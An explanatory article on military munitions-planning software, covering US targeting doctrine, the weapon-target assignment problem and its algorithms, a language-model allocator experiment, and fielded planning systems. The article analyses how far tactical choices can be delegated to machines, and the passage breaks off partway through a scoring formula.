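# Munitions-planning software and the step-by-step transfer of tactical decisions to machines

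## Where does the choice of munition fall in planning a strike?

Munitions-planning software helps armed forces decide which weapon to use on each target, which aircraft or launcher should deliver it, and the order of the strikes. A munition is a bomb, shell, missile or similar item that can be used only once. The software is a type of decision-support system, which gathers information, ranks options or recommends an action, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Some officers and scholars argue that machines will take over the routine part of these decisions anyway, through a series of small changes that each look sensible, without anyone deciding on the whole transfer. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what the decisions are, and choosing a munition involves more of them than one might expect.

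In the American procedure, used here as an example because it is public in some detail, the choice of munition belongs mainly to the third of six phases of targeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which applies to all the US services, defines targeting as selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The phases are, in order, the commander's objectives and guidance, the development and ranking of targets, the analysis of what could affect them, the commander's decision and the assignment of forces, the missions themselves, and the assessment of results. Choosing the munition is called weaponeering, which means working out what type of weapon, and how many, would achieve a set effect on one target. Even people in the trade confuse weaponeering with targeting as a whole, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Pamphlet 14-210 USAF Intel Targeting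 Guide* reminds readers that it is only one function of targeting.

The six phases have no fixed timetable, but air strikes need one because aircraft fly on a daily schedule. The joint air tasking cycle produces that schedule. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, sets out the cycle's stages hour by hour.

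### One bridge, seventy-two hours

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the example of a ground commander who wants a bridge destroyed at a particular moment to create a trap. This section adapts that example to a road bridge over a river, some way behind the enemy's front, with a small town on the east bank. Times are in hours before the start of the day on which the aircraft fly.

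Between hour 72 and hour 60, staff officers turn the guidance of the joint force commander (the officer in charge of all the services' forces in the operation) into an Air Operations Directive. The guidance might be to stop an enemy armoured brigade from getting back across the river, and nobody needs to have mentioned the bridge yet. The guidance also covers priorities, restrictions, and who may approve what.

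Target development and nomination run from hour 60 to hour 36. Analysts ask how much the bridge matters to the enemy, whether the enemy could use another crossing, and how many days engineers would need to repair it. They pick aimpoints, perhaps a particular pier. They check the bridge against the no-strike list, which covers places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals and schools, and a board confirms that an attack would comply with the law of war and the commander's guidance. The land forces then nominate the bridge, and it joins the other nominations on a draft list. If the draft holds more targets than the force can strike, staff draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. The commander approves the final version, called the joint integrated prioritized target list, which locks at hour 36.

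Weaponeering and allocation have already begun by then, and run for 30 hours, from hour 48 to hour 18. Weaponeers enter into a program the bridge's size, shape and hardness, the damage they want, and delivery conditions such as altitude and angle of fall. The program predicts the effect of a given weapon, or the number of weapons needed. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one guided bomb has a 60% chance of dropping the span, and the commander wants at least 90%. If the bombs succeed or fail independently, $n$ of them drop the span with probability $1-(1-0.6)^n$, which is 84% for two bombs and about 94% for three, so the strike needs three. This assumes that every bomb reaches the bridge. Planners run separate attrition models for the chance that the aircraft gets there. If each bomb travels on its own aircraft with an 80% chance of arriving, the chance per bomb falls to 48% and the strike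 needs four.

The answer also depends on what "destroy" means. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a building, which a commander may want to make unusable temporarily or permanently, or leave standing while destroying its contents. Similarly, cratering a bridge's deck is a different task from dropping a span. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the planners who assign forces normally want several weaponeering solutions per target, ranked by effectiveness, each with an estimate of collateral damage.

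The other half of this stage is allocation, in which planners divide the available aircraft, crews and weapons among all the missions and put the missions in sequence. In principle, they choose the weapon first and then the aircraft. But they cannot know exactly what will be available on the day, so flying units commonly promise a set number of sorties (single flights by single aircraft) with a standard "general purpose" load, and planners match targets to those. Many targets therefore get a weapon chosen before they were on the list. If the bridge needs something unusual, the planners and the unit have to arrange it together. The result is the Master Air Attack Plan, due at about hour 24.

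From hour 18 to hour 12, the staff convert that plan into orders. The main one, the Air Tasking Order, covers one 24-hour period and gives each mission its aircraft, call signs, target location, time on target, radio frequencies and refuelling arrangements. Two companion documents cover special instructions and the use of airspace. The squadrons then have twelve hours for their own detailed planning before the flying day begins.

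The decision stays open during that day, at least formally. If it becomes apparent that the bridge is no longer a lawful target, the force must cancel or suspend the attack. Afterwards, analysts estimate the physical damage, compare the bombs' performance with the prediction, look for harm to the town, and recommend whether to strike again. Their findings inform the next target list.

### Why it takes three days

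After guidance on Monday morning, aircraft can bomb the bridge on Thursday at the earliest, or early on Friday if the strike comes late in the flying day. Each day needs its own order, so the staff are preparing about three orders while aircrews carry out a fourth.

Most of the delay comes from matching resources to targets, and a cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets. For each one, planners choose a weapon, then an aircraft that can carry it past the air defences, then a crew, then any escorts, jamming, surveillance and rescue cover needed, then tankers for all of those aircraft. The best match is often unavailable, so they have to try again. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe target lists kept in spreadsheets and slides, with separate copies at separate headquarters. This slows planning, and it is dangerous because a planner with an old copy may not know that a target has moved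 to the no-strike list.

Late changes cause the most trouble in the cycle. Pulling one aircraft off its mission disrupts the plans for its tanker, its escort and anything else that depended on them, and staff can rarely trace all the consequences by hand in the time they have. One of the two authors watched General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent.

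The 72-hour timetable appears in the joint doctrine of 2018 and in a 2024 Air Force manual, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace it back to the Vietnam War. Their account of the choke points relies on a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers, which they call somewhat dated but say they checked against the 2024 manual. The chart in the doctrine is "notional", so a real headquarters may take more or less than 72 hours.

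### Artillery and late targets

Artillery planning follows the same logic but requires little of the matching described above, because a gun or rocket battery needs no tanker, escort or aircrew. The US Army has also automated more of the remaining work. Once a person approves, the Maven Smart System, the Army's AI-enabled targeting software, can send target data and fire orders straight to the system that controls the guns. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect ammunition to become the bottleneck, because batteries that fire faster run out sooner, and the stock reports on which resupply depends have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

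Aircraft can also strike faster than the 72-hour cycle allows. The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which handles targets that planners know about in time to schedule. Dynamic targeting handles those that are found too late or change in importance after the target list is locked. It has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Weaponeering happens in the target step, along with the legal checks, the collateral damage estimate and the decision to strike. A single aircraft with sensors and weapons may complete the first five steps by itself, after a much shorter approval process. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022) covers the details, but its distribution is restricted.

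Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in timing, and the U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate them with fixed and moving targets. If the enemy brigade reaches the river a day early, the bridge becomes a dynamic target even though it has not moved. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) similarly describes revised procedures that treat dynamic targeting as a process rather than a type of mission. Commanders hold back only a few aircraft for late targets, so dozens of changes at a day's notice fit neither the deliberate nor the dynamic process well. The choice of weapon for late targets is presumably also limited to what those aircraft already carry.

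### The choices inside a strike

Military writers sort decisions by level. A tactical decision falls within a single engagement or mission, such as aiming at a bridge's middle pier rather than its deck. An operational decision concerns the campaign, such as whether to trap a brigade west of a river. Whether to carry the war across a border is a strategic decision. These levels describe a decision's scope and are a poor guide to how much is at stake. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco class NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 as a tactical error, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that bad targeting at the tactical level can do serious strategic damage.

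Systems also differ in how much they leave to a person. As the Army uses it for artillery, Maven is decision support, because a person approves the orders before they go out. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have had such a mode, which engages incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switch it on. Many arrangements fall between these two.

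The argument about machines taking over is mostly about routine decisions, meaning those that recur often, in a known form, with an agreed measure of success. US doctrine does not sort its own steps by that test, but its descriptions of them are full enough to try. An order to bomb the bridge contains at least six choices:

1. Whether to strike at all. This needs judgement about aims and, with a town on the bank, about civilians. Where a strike may harm civilians, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out settling the matter solely by a "mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds set criteria, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.
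2. What effect to seek. This is also a judgement about aims. The commander's own troops may need the bridge in a fortnight, which argues for damage that engineers can repair.
3. Which weapon, and how many. Mostly routine, once somebody has fixed the effect, the required probability and the limit on collateral damage. It stops being routine when the bomb most likely to drop the span is also the one most likely to kill people in the town.
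4. Which platform. Largely routine: a question of range, load, availability and air defences. How much danger to accept for the crew is a matter for the commander.
5. When. Scheduling hundreds of missions is routine work. The hour for this one may not be, because the trap fails if the brigade has already crossed, and civilians may use the bridge by day.
6. What to keep in reserve. It looks like stock-keeping, but it turns on what the commander expects tomorrow and which later targets matter more than this one. That is a judgement about aims, though a force can turn it into a standing rule.

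The third choice is hard to assign entirely to people or to machines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe automated programs that already propose the best pairing of weapon and platform, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI tools are unlikely to do weaponeering reliably and want experienced people to keep doing it. Both can be right, because the calculation is automatic once someone has supplied the aimpoint, the damage criterion and the delivery conditions, and much of the skill probably lies in supplying them.

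The routine choices can also affect the others. Suppose every weapon that could drop the span would also endanger the town beyond the limit. The weaponeering result then reopens the question of whether to strike. Or suppose allocation leaves too few aircraft for four bombs. Under joint doctrine, the air commander may then settle for a lesser effect, look for other means, or accept that the objective will go unmet this cycle. In both cases, the options that reach commanders affect what they decide to want, so the person or program that prepares those options has some influence on the decision. The U.S. Air Force disparagingly uses the term "target servicing" for planning that loses touch with the commander's objectives and merely matches available resources to targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also consider software ideally suited to matching resources to missions, because delivery companies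 already solve a version of the problem every day.

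## How does a computer match weapons to targets?

Allocating scarce weapons is difficult because a target may need several, any of them may fail, and each extra weapon on the same target adds less than the one before. Operations researchers call the mathematical form of this task the weapon-target assignment problem. Weaponeering supplies the chance that one bomb will bring down a bridge, and solving the assignment problem means deciding how many bombs the bridge should get when a depot and a radar need bombs too.

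Much of the published work concerns air defence, where the weapons are interceptors and the targets are incoming missiles. Kline's (2018) US Air Force Institute of Technology dissertation, *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, surveys sixty years of this work. The same mathematics applies to attacks on ground targets.

### The formula

The basic version is static: the force commits all its weapons at once and learns the results afterwards. Manne introduced it in *A Target-Assignment Problem* (1958), and Kline writes it as

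$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n} V_j \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_{ij} \le w_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad x_{ij} \in \{0,1,2,\dots\}$$

- $n$ is the number of targets and $m$ the number of weapon types.
- $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, a number for how much destroying it matters.
- $p_{ij}$ is the kill probability: the chance that one weapon of type $i$ destroys target $j$. For an air strike it has to include the chance that the aircraft gets there.
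- $w_i$ is the number of weapons of type $i$ in stock.
- $x_{ij}$ is the number of weapons of type $i$ that go to target $j$. These are the only quantities the computer can change.

A weapon of type $i$ fails against target $j$ with probability $1-p_{ij}$. The product ($\prod$ means "multiply together") is the chance that every weapon sent to the target fails, provided that they fail independently. Multiplying this chance by $V_j$ and adding up over the targets ($\sum$) gives the expected surviving value, which is the average that would remain if the same attack took place many times. The computer must find the whole numbers $x_{ij}$ that minimize this value. That is the same as maximizing the expected value destroyed, which is easier to follow by hand.

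Suppose a force has four identical weapons, each with a 50% chance of destroying whatever it attacks, and three targets: a depot worth 10 points, a radar worth 6 and a truck park worth 4. (The numbers in all the examples are invented.) One weapon used on the depot destroys an expected 5 points. A second adds 2.5, because it helps only if the first fails.

| Target | Value | First weapon adds | Second adds | Third adds |
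|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Radar | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Truck park | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The best plan uses the four largest gains in the table, which are 5, 3, 2.5 and 2. The depot gets two weapons, the radar and the truck park get one each, and the force destroys an expected 12.5 points out of 20.

Now suppose an analyst raises the truck park's value to 12, perhaps after a report of missile launchers there. Its row becomes 6, 3 and 1.5. The four largest gains are now 6, 5, 3 and 3, so the same algorithm gives the truck park two weapons and reduces the depot to one.

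The truck park gets no weapons if its value is below 3 and one if its value is between 3 and 10. The plan changes again at 10, so an analyst could raise the value from 4 to 9 with no effect, but raising it from 9 to 11 would take a weapon away from the depot. Whoever sets the values therefore has a lot of influence over the plan but can't easily predict the effect of a particular number.

### Why the obvious method can fail

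A greedy method takes the biggest available gain at each step, as in the table. *On Optimum Target Assignments* (denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling, 1959) presented an early algorithm for targets of different values. As Kline notes, its model assumes that all weapons are equally effective against a given target, and under that assumption the greedy method always finds the best plan.

A greedy plan, which makes the best single pairing first, can do badly when the weapons differ. Suppose a hangar and a bunker are each worth 10 points. Weapon A has a 90% chance of destroying the hangar and an 80% chance of destroying the bunker. Weapon B has an 80% chance against the hangar but only 10% against the bunker. The greedy plan sends A to the hangar, for an expected 9 points. B can then add at most 1 point, by going to the bunker, for a total of 10. If the weapons swap targets, each is expected to score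 8 points, for a total of 16. (Sending both to the hangar gives 9.8, and sending both to the bunker gives 8.2.) The greedy plan does worse because it uses A, the only weapon likely to destroy the bunker, on the hangar.

With two weapons and two targets, checking all four plans is easy. With 20 different weapons and 20 targets, there are $20^{20}$ plans, or about $10^{26}$, even if the force has to fire every weapon. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than three billion years to check them all.

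Clever methods can skip nearly all of those plans, but there is probably a limit to how well they can do. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986, as Kline recounts, that the problem is NP-complete. Strictly, the proof applies to the yes-or-no question of whether any plan leaves no more than a given amount of value surviving. A computer can check a proposed plan very quickly, but nobody knows a method that is sure to find such a plan quickly in every large case. Such a method would also solve thousands of other problems that have resisted computer scientists for decades. The proof concerns worst cases, so most of the problems that a force actually meets may still be solvable quickly.

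### From 20 targets to 10,000

In 1958, Manne showed that linear programming, a standard technique for problems in which each quantity contributes in proportion to its size, would usually give a close approximation of the true answer.

After the 1986 proof, designers of missile defence software had a reason to stop seeking guaranteed optimal plans. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), written for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme, cites NP-completeness as its reason for using heuristics, which usually find a good plan quickly but without a guarantee. A Naval Research Laboratory collection for the same programme included a genetic search, which combines and mutates candidate plans, and a greedy method that could backtrack.

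Kline's dissertation describes a heuristic that can improve on a greedy plan. It makes a plan by a greedy rule, forbids part of that plan, and solves again to see if the result improves. Applied by hand to the hangar and the bunker, using a plain greedy rule, the heuristic finds the plan worth 16 once it forbids sending A to the hangar. Kline aimed for what he calls "real-time" performance, meaning an answer within a missile's flight time from launch to impact.

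Exact methods, which guarantee the best plan, usually begin by taking logarithms to turn the product in the formula into a sum. Each weapon then adds a fixed amount, $-\ln(1-p_{ij})$, to a running total $y_j$ for its target, and the target survives with probability $e^{-y_j}$. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, replaces the curve $e^{-y_j}$ with short straight lines just above and below it. Ordinary software for linear problems with whole-number variables can then solve the problem to any chosen precision.

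Rewriting the formula also makes the answers more trustworthy. Kline reports that a commercial solver called BARON, working on the original formula, wrongly labelled plans optimal about 21% of the time. A logarithmic version was more reliable. An "optimal" label therefore depends on the software as well as the plan, and somebody has to test whether it is correct.

In 2007, Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues wrote in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* that no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets, and they presented one that handled 80 of each. It used branch and bound, which divides the possible plans into groups, calculates the best result each group could possibly contain, and discards any group whose best case is worse than a plan already found. They also found almost optimal plans for 200 weapons and 200 targets within a few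 seconds.

In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) added column generation. The program begins with a small selection of building blocks, each of which could be a package of weapons for one target, and brings in others only when they could improve the plan. They report that the method scales to problems with 10,000 targets and weapons on a laptop. They also report exact solutions in seconds to problems that used to take hours. These are separate results, so they don't show that a problem with 10,000 targets can be solved in seconds.

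Machine learning is another way to assign weapons quickly. *A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) describes a model that learned to assign weapons by trial and error and outperformed selected exact and heuristic algorithms. An exact method finds the best possible plan if it runs to completion, so any advantage over exact methods must be in speed or in the quality of the plan found within a time limit.

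Assigning weapons to the hundreds of targets in an air planning cycle is no longer very difficult on its own. But a full Master Air Attack Plan would need extra variables and limits for tankers, escorts and so on, and the speed records above don't cover that.

### Firing in rounds

The static formula assumes that nobody checks the results until every weapon has been fired. A force can often do better by checking between shots. Suppose it has two weapons for one target, each with a 50% chance of destroying it. If it fires both together, the target survives only if both fail, so the chance of destroying it is 75%. If it fires one and then fires the other only if the target is still there, the chance is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5$, which is also 75%. Norkin shows that the two chances are equal for any number of shots. But in the two-weapon case, the force needs the second weapon only half the time,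 so checking reduces the average number used from 2 to 1.5.

The saving depends on having time for another shot and on seeing correctly whether the first one hit. If one miss in five looks like a hit, the force sometimes stops firing too early, and the chance of success falls from 75% to 70%. If some hits look like misses, the force wastes weapons.

Problems with several rounds are called dynamic, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to hold back. The number of possible situations multiplies with each round, so researchers often look for simple rules that come close to the best policy. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, study a defender who can fire a fixed number of shots per round and learns after each round which threats remain. Three measures of success seem reasonable for this defender:

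- the expected time until every threat is gone, which should be short;
- the chance that every threat is gone by a deadline;
- the number of useful shots before the deadline, as against shots spent on a threat that is already dead.

These goals call for different firing rules. For speed and for deadlines, Chen and colleagues recommend a greedy rule that maximises the chance of destroying every threat. For saving ammunition, they recommend one that maximises the number of useful shots. With just two threats, if the defender wants to beat a deadline or save ammunition, the best opening round concentrates more on the harder threat the further away the deadline is, presumably because there will be time to deal with the easier one later.

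They also found that a very crude rule, spreading fire evenly over the remaining threats, does well. It is optimal on all three measures if the threats are equally hard to destroy or if the defender has only two shots per round. When the number of shots per round grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, the rule takes at most a fixed number of rounds longer than the best possible policy, however large the attack. They recommend it when nobody knows how hard each threat is to destroy. These results assume that shots succeed or fail independently and that all threats matter equally.

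### Allocation without a central computer

So far one computer has held all the data. If the enemy jams radios or tracks their signals, aircraft and launchers may have to agree on a plan with few messages. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), funded by Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, presents a method for this. Each platform knows its own weapons and has a shared list of targets and their values. It calculates how much each of its weapons would improve the current plan and sends the results to the others as bids. Every platform then goes through the combined bids in the same order, from the largest gain down. When it accepts a bid, it deletes any others that involve the same weapon or targets, because their calculated gains are no longer correct. The remaining gains add up exactly, so the platforms can make many changes in one round of messages.

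Mammadov and colleagues compared this method with two older distributed methods on 100 random problems with up to 30 targets, 15 platforms and 10 weapons per platform. Their method gave better plans after one round of messages and continued to do so through six rounds. One of the older methods can assign only one weapon to each target, which Mammadov and colleagues acknowledge puts it at a disadvantage here. In much smaller cases, with at most five targets and nine weapons, the computer could check every plan to find the best one, and the new method came very close to it within one or two rounds.

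Those are medians over random cases, and individual cases can go badly. The method stops when no change to a single weapon would help. In a hand calculation for the hangar and the bunker, it accepts A for the hangar and B for the bunker, worth 10 points. Moving A alone to the bunker gives 8.2, and moving B alone to the hangar gives 9.8, so it stops and misses the swap, which is worth 16. Random problems with many weapons probably have few stopping points this far below the best score. A real stockpile, with a few weapons that can do a job no others can, might have more.

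The target values are the only thing that every platform in this design needs in common. The calculation no longer happens in one central place, but someone or something still has to supply the list of values.

### A language model as the allocator

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center replaced the optimisation with a large language model. They object that the standard methods require an engineer to decide in advance how to weigh distance, closing speed and threat against each other, when weights that suit one situation may not suit the next. They hoped a language model could make the trade-off from context.

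At each decision point, the program writes a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contains the distances and closing speeds between interceptors and targets, the time until each target reaches the asset it threatens, a threat level for each target, a priority for each asset, and the previous assignment. The model returns a list with one target number per interceptor. The program checks the list's format, queries the model again if the list is malformed, and uses a conventional solver after repeated failures. A reply takes one to two seconds, and conventional guidance steers the interceptors between replies.

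The test was a single two-dimensional simulation with three assets to protect, ten incoming targets that did not manoeuvre, and ten interceptors already in flight. The interceptors stopped all ten targets. Autenrieb and Ostermann compared the language model with three conventional baselines: the Hungarian algorithm (an exact method for one-to-one matching), mixed-integer linear programming, and an auction method. They describe the baselines' performance as "similar or comparable" but give no figures. They conclude that the language model's decisions were as good as those of conventional optimisation in this case.

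The result is weak evidence even for that. Each interceptor goes to exactly one target, and the conventional version adds up the costs of the pairings without kill probabilities, so the problem is much easier than Manne's. The Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly, and ten interceptors against ten targets is a trivial case. The opening assignment came from either the Hungarian algorithm or a random start, and the model's instructions were to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. If the run began with the Hungarian plan, a program that copied its input would probably have done about as well, since the targets flew straight.

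Autenrieb and Ostermann also claim that the model makes decisions easier to interpret, but their sample reply doesn't support this. According to its explanation, two interceptors have new targets, yet the list of assignments is identical to the previous one in the sample prompt. They label it a "potential" response, so it may only illustrate the format. Still, an operator would need to catch this kind of mismatch between an explanation and a decision.

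The paper presents the work as a proof of concept and leaves thorough benchmarking for later. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and current models are far stronger, so the test is also a poor guide to what they could do. A more informative test would score each method on many scenarios with mixed weapons, uncertain kills and bad opening plans.

In the experiment, the engineers no longer set numerical weights, but the model still receives threat levels and asset priorities as numbers, and the prompt still specifies which things to prefer. The model replaces a formula that anyone could read, and nobody can directly inspect how it weighs these factors against each other.

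### What the formula takes as given

All of these methods start with numbers and rules supplied from outside. Some are estimates of fact, which people can correct in light of later events, and others are judgements about what matters.

Kill probabilities are estimates. Suppose each of the four weapons in the opening example has a 20% chance of destroying its target instead of 50%. The plan's expected score is then 5.6 points, not the forecast 12.5. The best plan at 20% would put three weapons on the depot and one on the radar, for about 6.1 points. The chosen plan is therefore about 8% worse than the best one, while the forecast is more than double the correct figure. A commander who used the forecast to decide whether to order a follow-up strike would be making a bigger mistake than the one in assigning the weapons.

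The formula also assumes that each weapon succeeds or fails independently, which is often doubtful. Weapons aimed with the same coordinates will all miss if the coordinates are wrong. If that happens 20% of the time, and each weapon has a 62.5% chance of destroying the target otherwise, each weapon's overall chance is 50%. Two weapons then destroy the target 69% of the time, compared with the formula's 75%, and four destroy it 78% of the time, compared with 94%. No number of weapons can raise the chance above 80%. A program that assumes independence will tend to assign more weapons to a target when the force should be checking the coordinates.

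Target values are different, because no test could show that a depot is worth 10. They come from staff work on objectives and target lists, and they reflect the commander's view of what the attack is for. The choice of how to measure success is also a judgement. Norkin points out that expected value is an average, which may not be enough when some targets must be destroyed almost for certain, and proposes a minimum kill probability for those targets. If the commander insists on 75% for the truck park at its original value of 4, the program assigns it two weapons, and the expected total falls from 12.5 to 11. The program cannot work out whether the extra certainty is worth the loss of 1.5 points.

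The formula has no term for civilians. Mammadov and colleagues write that advanced assignment algorithms "minimize collateral damage", but their own objective contains only the value of surviving targets and the cost of weapons. Better accuracy and fewer wasted shots might well reduce harm, but to limit it directly, staff have to add a constraint or a penalty. If homes stand near the depot, they could allow no more than one weapon there. The best plan would then assign one weapon to the depot, two to the radar and one to the truck park, for a value of 11.5. They could instead subtract a penalty for expected harm, which means deciding how much a civilian life counts against target value. Both methods are easy to program, but joint doctrine does not allow a numerical process alone to settle such questions.

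The static formula assigns no value to keeping a weapon for later. Any weapon with some chance of success reduces the surviving value a little, so the best plan fires everything, even at targets that hardly matter. Papers by Norkin and by Mammadov and colleagues both correct this by subtracting a penalty for each weapon fired. With a penalty of 2.2 points, the fourth weapon in the opening example is held back, because firing it would gain only 2.

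The value of saving a weapon depends on a forecast of future targets and a judgement about their worth. If there is a 60% chance that another target worth 10 turns up tomorrow, saving the spare weapon is worth an expected 3 points, against 2 for firing it today. Below a 40% chance, it is better to fire it today. Kline uses a two-stage model in which the defender knows only the probabilities of different sizes for a later wave, and runs simulations to estimate what each type of interceptor will be worth when that wave arrives. In an early Stanford memo on automating missile defence, Callero had a program adjust its own decision rule with experience to account for the defence's strength against later attacks as well as immediate losses. In both cases software estimates the value of holding back, but only after a person has specified what kinds of attack to expect or simulate.

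### Handing over the calculation and handing over the inputs

A force gives up little when it lets a computer do only the calculation. Once the inputs are fixed, plans can be ranked by score, and an independent program can check the result. People doing the calculation by hand would sometimes choose the best match available at each step and end up with a worse plan overall. With hundreds of targets, they could check only a tiny share of the possible plans.

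Letting software set the inputs is different from letting it do the arithmetic. If software changes the truck park's value from 4 to 12, it has in effect moved a weapon from the depot to the truck park, and checking the arithmetic won't show whether that was right. The 1987 missile defence suite already took its inputs from a separate module that assessed the situation. With this design, a person can approve every plan without making the most important judgement, because the inputs already include it.

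Conversely, a commander could set the values, the limits on harm and the reserve, then let the resulting plans go out without further review. This delegates the individual choices to the program, but the main judgements are still the commander's. How much control this gives depends on whether the commander can foresee what the settings will lead to. As the truck park example showed, a large change in a value may have no effect, while a small one may reassign a weapon. With hundreds of targets, such effects are hard to predict without running the program many times.

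Calculation and judgement are also harder to separate than they appear in the formula. If the truck park has a value of exactly 10, two plans tie at 15.5 points, one sending the spare weapon to the depot and the other sending it to the truck park. The program has to break the tie, perhaps by taking whichever target comes first in the file. If there is a clinic next to the truck park and nobody has entered it as a limit, the order of the file would then determine whether a second weapon lands beside the clinic.

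## What does fielded planning software decide, and what does it leave to people?

Armed forces have had programs that propose a weapon for a target since at least the early 1980s, though several such programs never got beyond the laboratory. Nearly all come with an assurance that a person approves the result. They differ in which of the six choices in a strike they cover and in how much a person can change after the program finishes.

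### BATTLE and the overloaded artillery officer

The Naval Research Laboratory built BATTLE for the US Marine Corps. It was an expert system, a program that imitates the reasoning of human specialists. It was meant to recommend how to allocate weapons to targets, according to *Decision support system for fire support command and control* (1983), an article in *Signal*. Its information came from forward observers, who spot targets for the guns and were to carry digital terminals that sent their reports in short bursts.

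A second publication under the same title explains the calculation. BATTLE first estimated each weapon's effectiveness against each target by passing the known facts through a network like that of PROSPECTOR, an expert system for finding minerals. It used a measure called merit to choose which missing fact to ask the user for. It then built a tree of possible allocations and used the effectiveness figures to decide which branches to explore and which to cut. If the search finished, it found the best plan for all the weapons together.

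JAYCOR's *Knowledge Engineering for the Marine Artillery Consultant Decision Aid* (1985), a contractor's final report to the laboratory, covers BATTLE and a related program, the Marine Artillery Consultant. Both were for the fire control officer, who decides which guns fire on which target, with what type of shell and how many volleys. The officer's workload varied widely, and JAYCOR thought that in busy periods a program could help by condensing the information or by taking over some tasks "at a reduced efficiency". By this reasoning, handing over part of the job made sense if the program was good enough at it when the officer had no time, even if it was no better than the officer.

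The programmers also gave BATTLE an alarm that stopped the search after a set period and displayed the best plan found so far, which might not be the best plan available. When they switched the related program to a new formula, they left figures from the old formula in its tables. One exponent therefore always came out above 80, far too high, and the recommendations varied wildly until the programmers corrected the tables. An officer who saw only the recommended guns and shells would have had trouble tracing the fault.

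Marines tested the BATTLE prototype, and the programmers changed or deleted most of the features the Marines disliked. JAYCOR describes demonstrations to senior naval officials and a move to a newer computer, but does not mention any use by a unit in the field.

### Software that carries orders

The Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS), in service since 2000–2001, automates much less of the choice of weapon. Lockheed Martin developed it to support the air tasking cycle. Staff enter the Master Air Attack Plan, which already matches targets with aircraft and weapons, and TBMCS converts it into the Air Tasking Order and its two companion documents in a rigid, machine-readable format. Squadrons then act on the order.

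Planning software saves much tedious work, but people still do most of the allocation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco attribute this to the data rather than the algorithms. In one of their examples, a target needs four long-range missiles, and a squadron has two available pilots and two F-35s that can carry two missiles each. A program with only those facts would schedule the mission. But pilots need a specific qualification to use the missile, and their qualifications are recorded in the squadron's own files, so someone has to ask the squadron.

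Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software with the right data to produce an allocation in minutes. Review and revision might bring the total to a few hours, instead of the 12 to 18 that the 2005 dissertation on the cycle implies. No such system exists yet. The Air Force is developing KRADOS, a cloud-based suite, to replace TBMCS and has installed it at selected air operations centres. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found several other tools in public sources, including one for scheduling crews, but as far as they could tell, none runs on live data at a centre. They also found no tool that manages the whole cycle.

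The Army and Marine Corps command and control their guns and rockets with a separate system, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS). It holds information about the firing units and can receive target assignments and fire orders from other software. In the setup that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, those assignments come from Maven, so the target and battery have already been chosen when an assignment reaches AFATDS. The soldiers at the guns only have to carry out the order.

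### RASP and the price of a minute

Airborne battle managers need a different kind of help with late targets, because the aircraft are already in the air. They work in control aircraft or in centres on the ground, and must decide which flight goes where. McLemore (2010), in *Strike Package-Target Pairing*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, found that they did this largely on paper. One operator wrote down targets from the radio, another tracked arriving aircraft, and a third compared the two lists.

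An expert took four minutes to pair five flights with four targets in a simple exercise. In simulators, operators had attacked moving targets with a type of satellite-guided bomb that is useless against them. Doctrine listed the factors to consider but gave no weights for most of them. Two competent operators could therefore make quite different pairings from the same lists, and their commander had no standard for judging between them.

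Earlier software had not solved this. One Navy system, REDS, required so much data entry that passing handwritten notes was often faster, and no battle management unit used it. Another, RAPT-OR, did a different job, helping the air operations centre fit urgent targets into the daily order. McLemore's model, Rapid Air Strike Pairing (RASP), keeps data entry to a minimum. For example, operators enter the point where a flight is circling instead of repeatedly updating its exact position.

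RASP first discards impossible pairings. The flight must have the right type of mission, its weapons must outrange the defences around the target, and the trip must fit within a limit based on its playtime, which is the time it can stay before heading home. Each remaining pairing gets a score:

$$R = \bigl(100 - 30(c-1) - q\bigr)\,\bigl(1-(1-p)^{w/n}\bigr)\,\bigl(100e^{-0.05t}\bigr)\,\bigl(100e^{-0.1f}\bigr)$$

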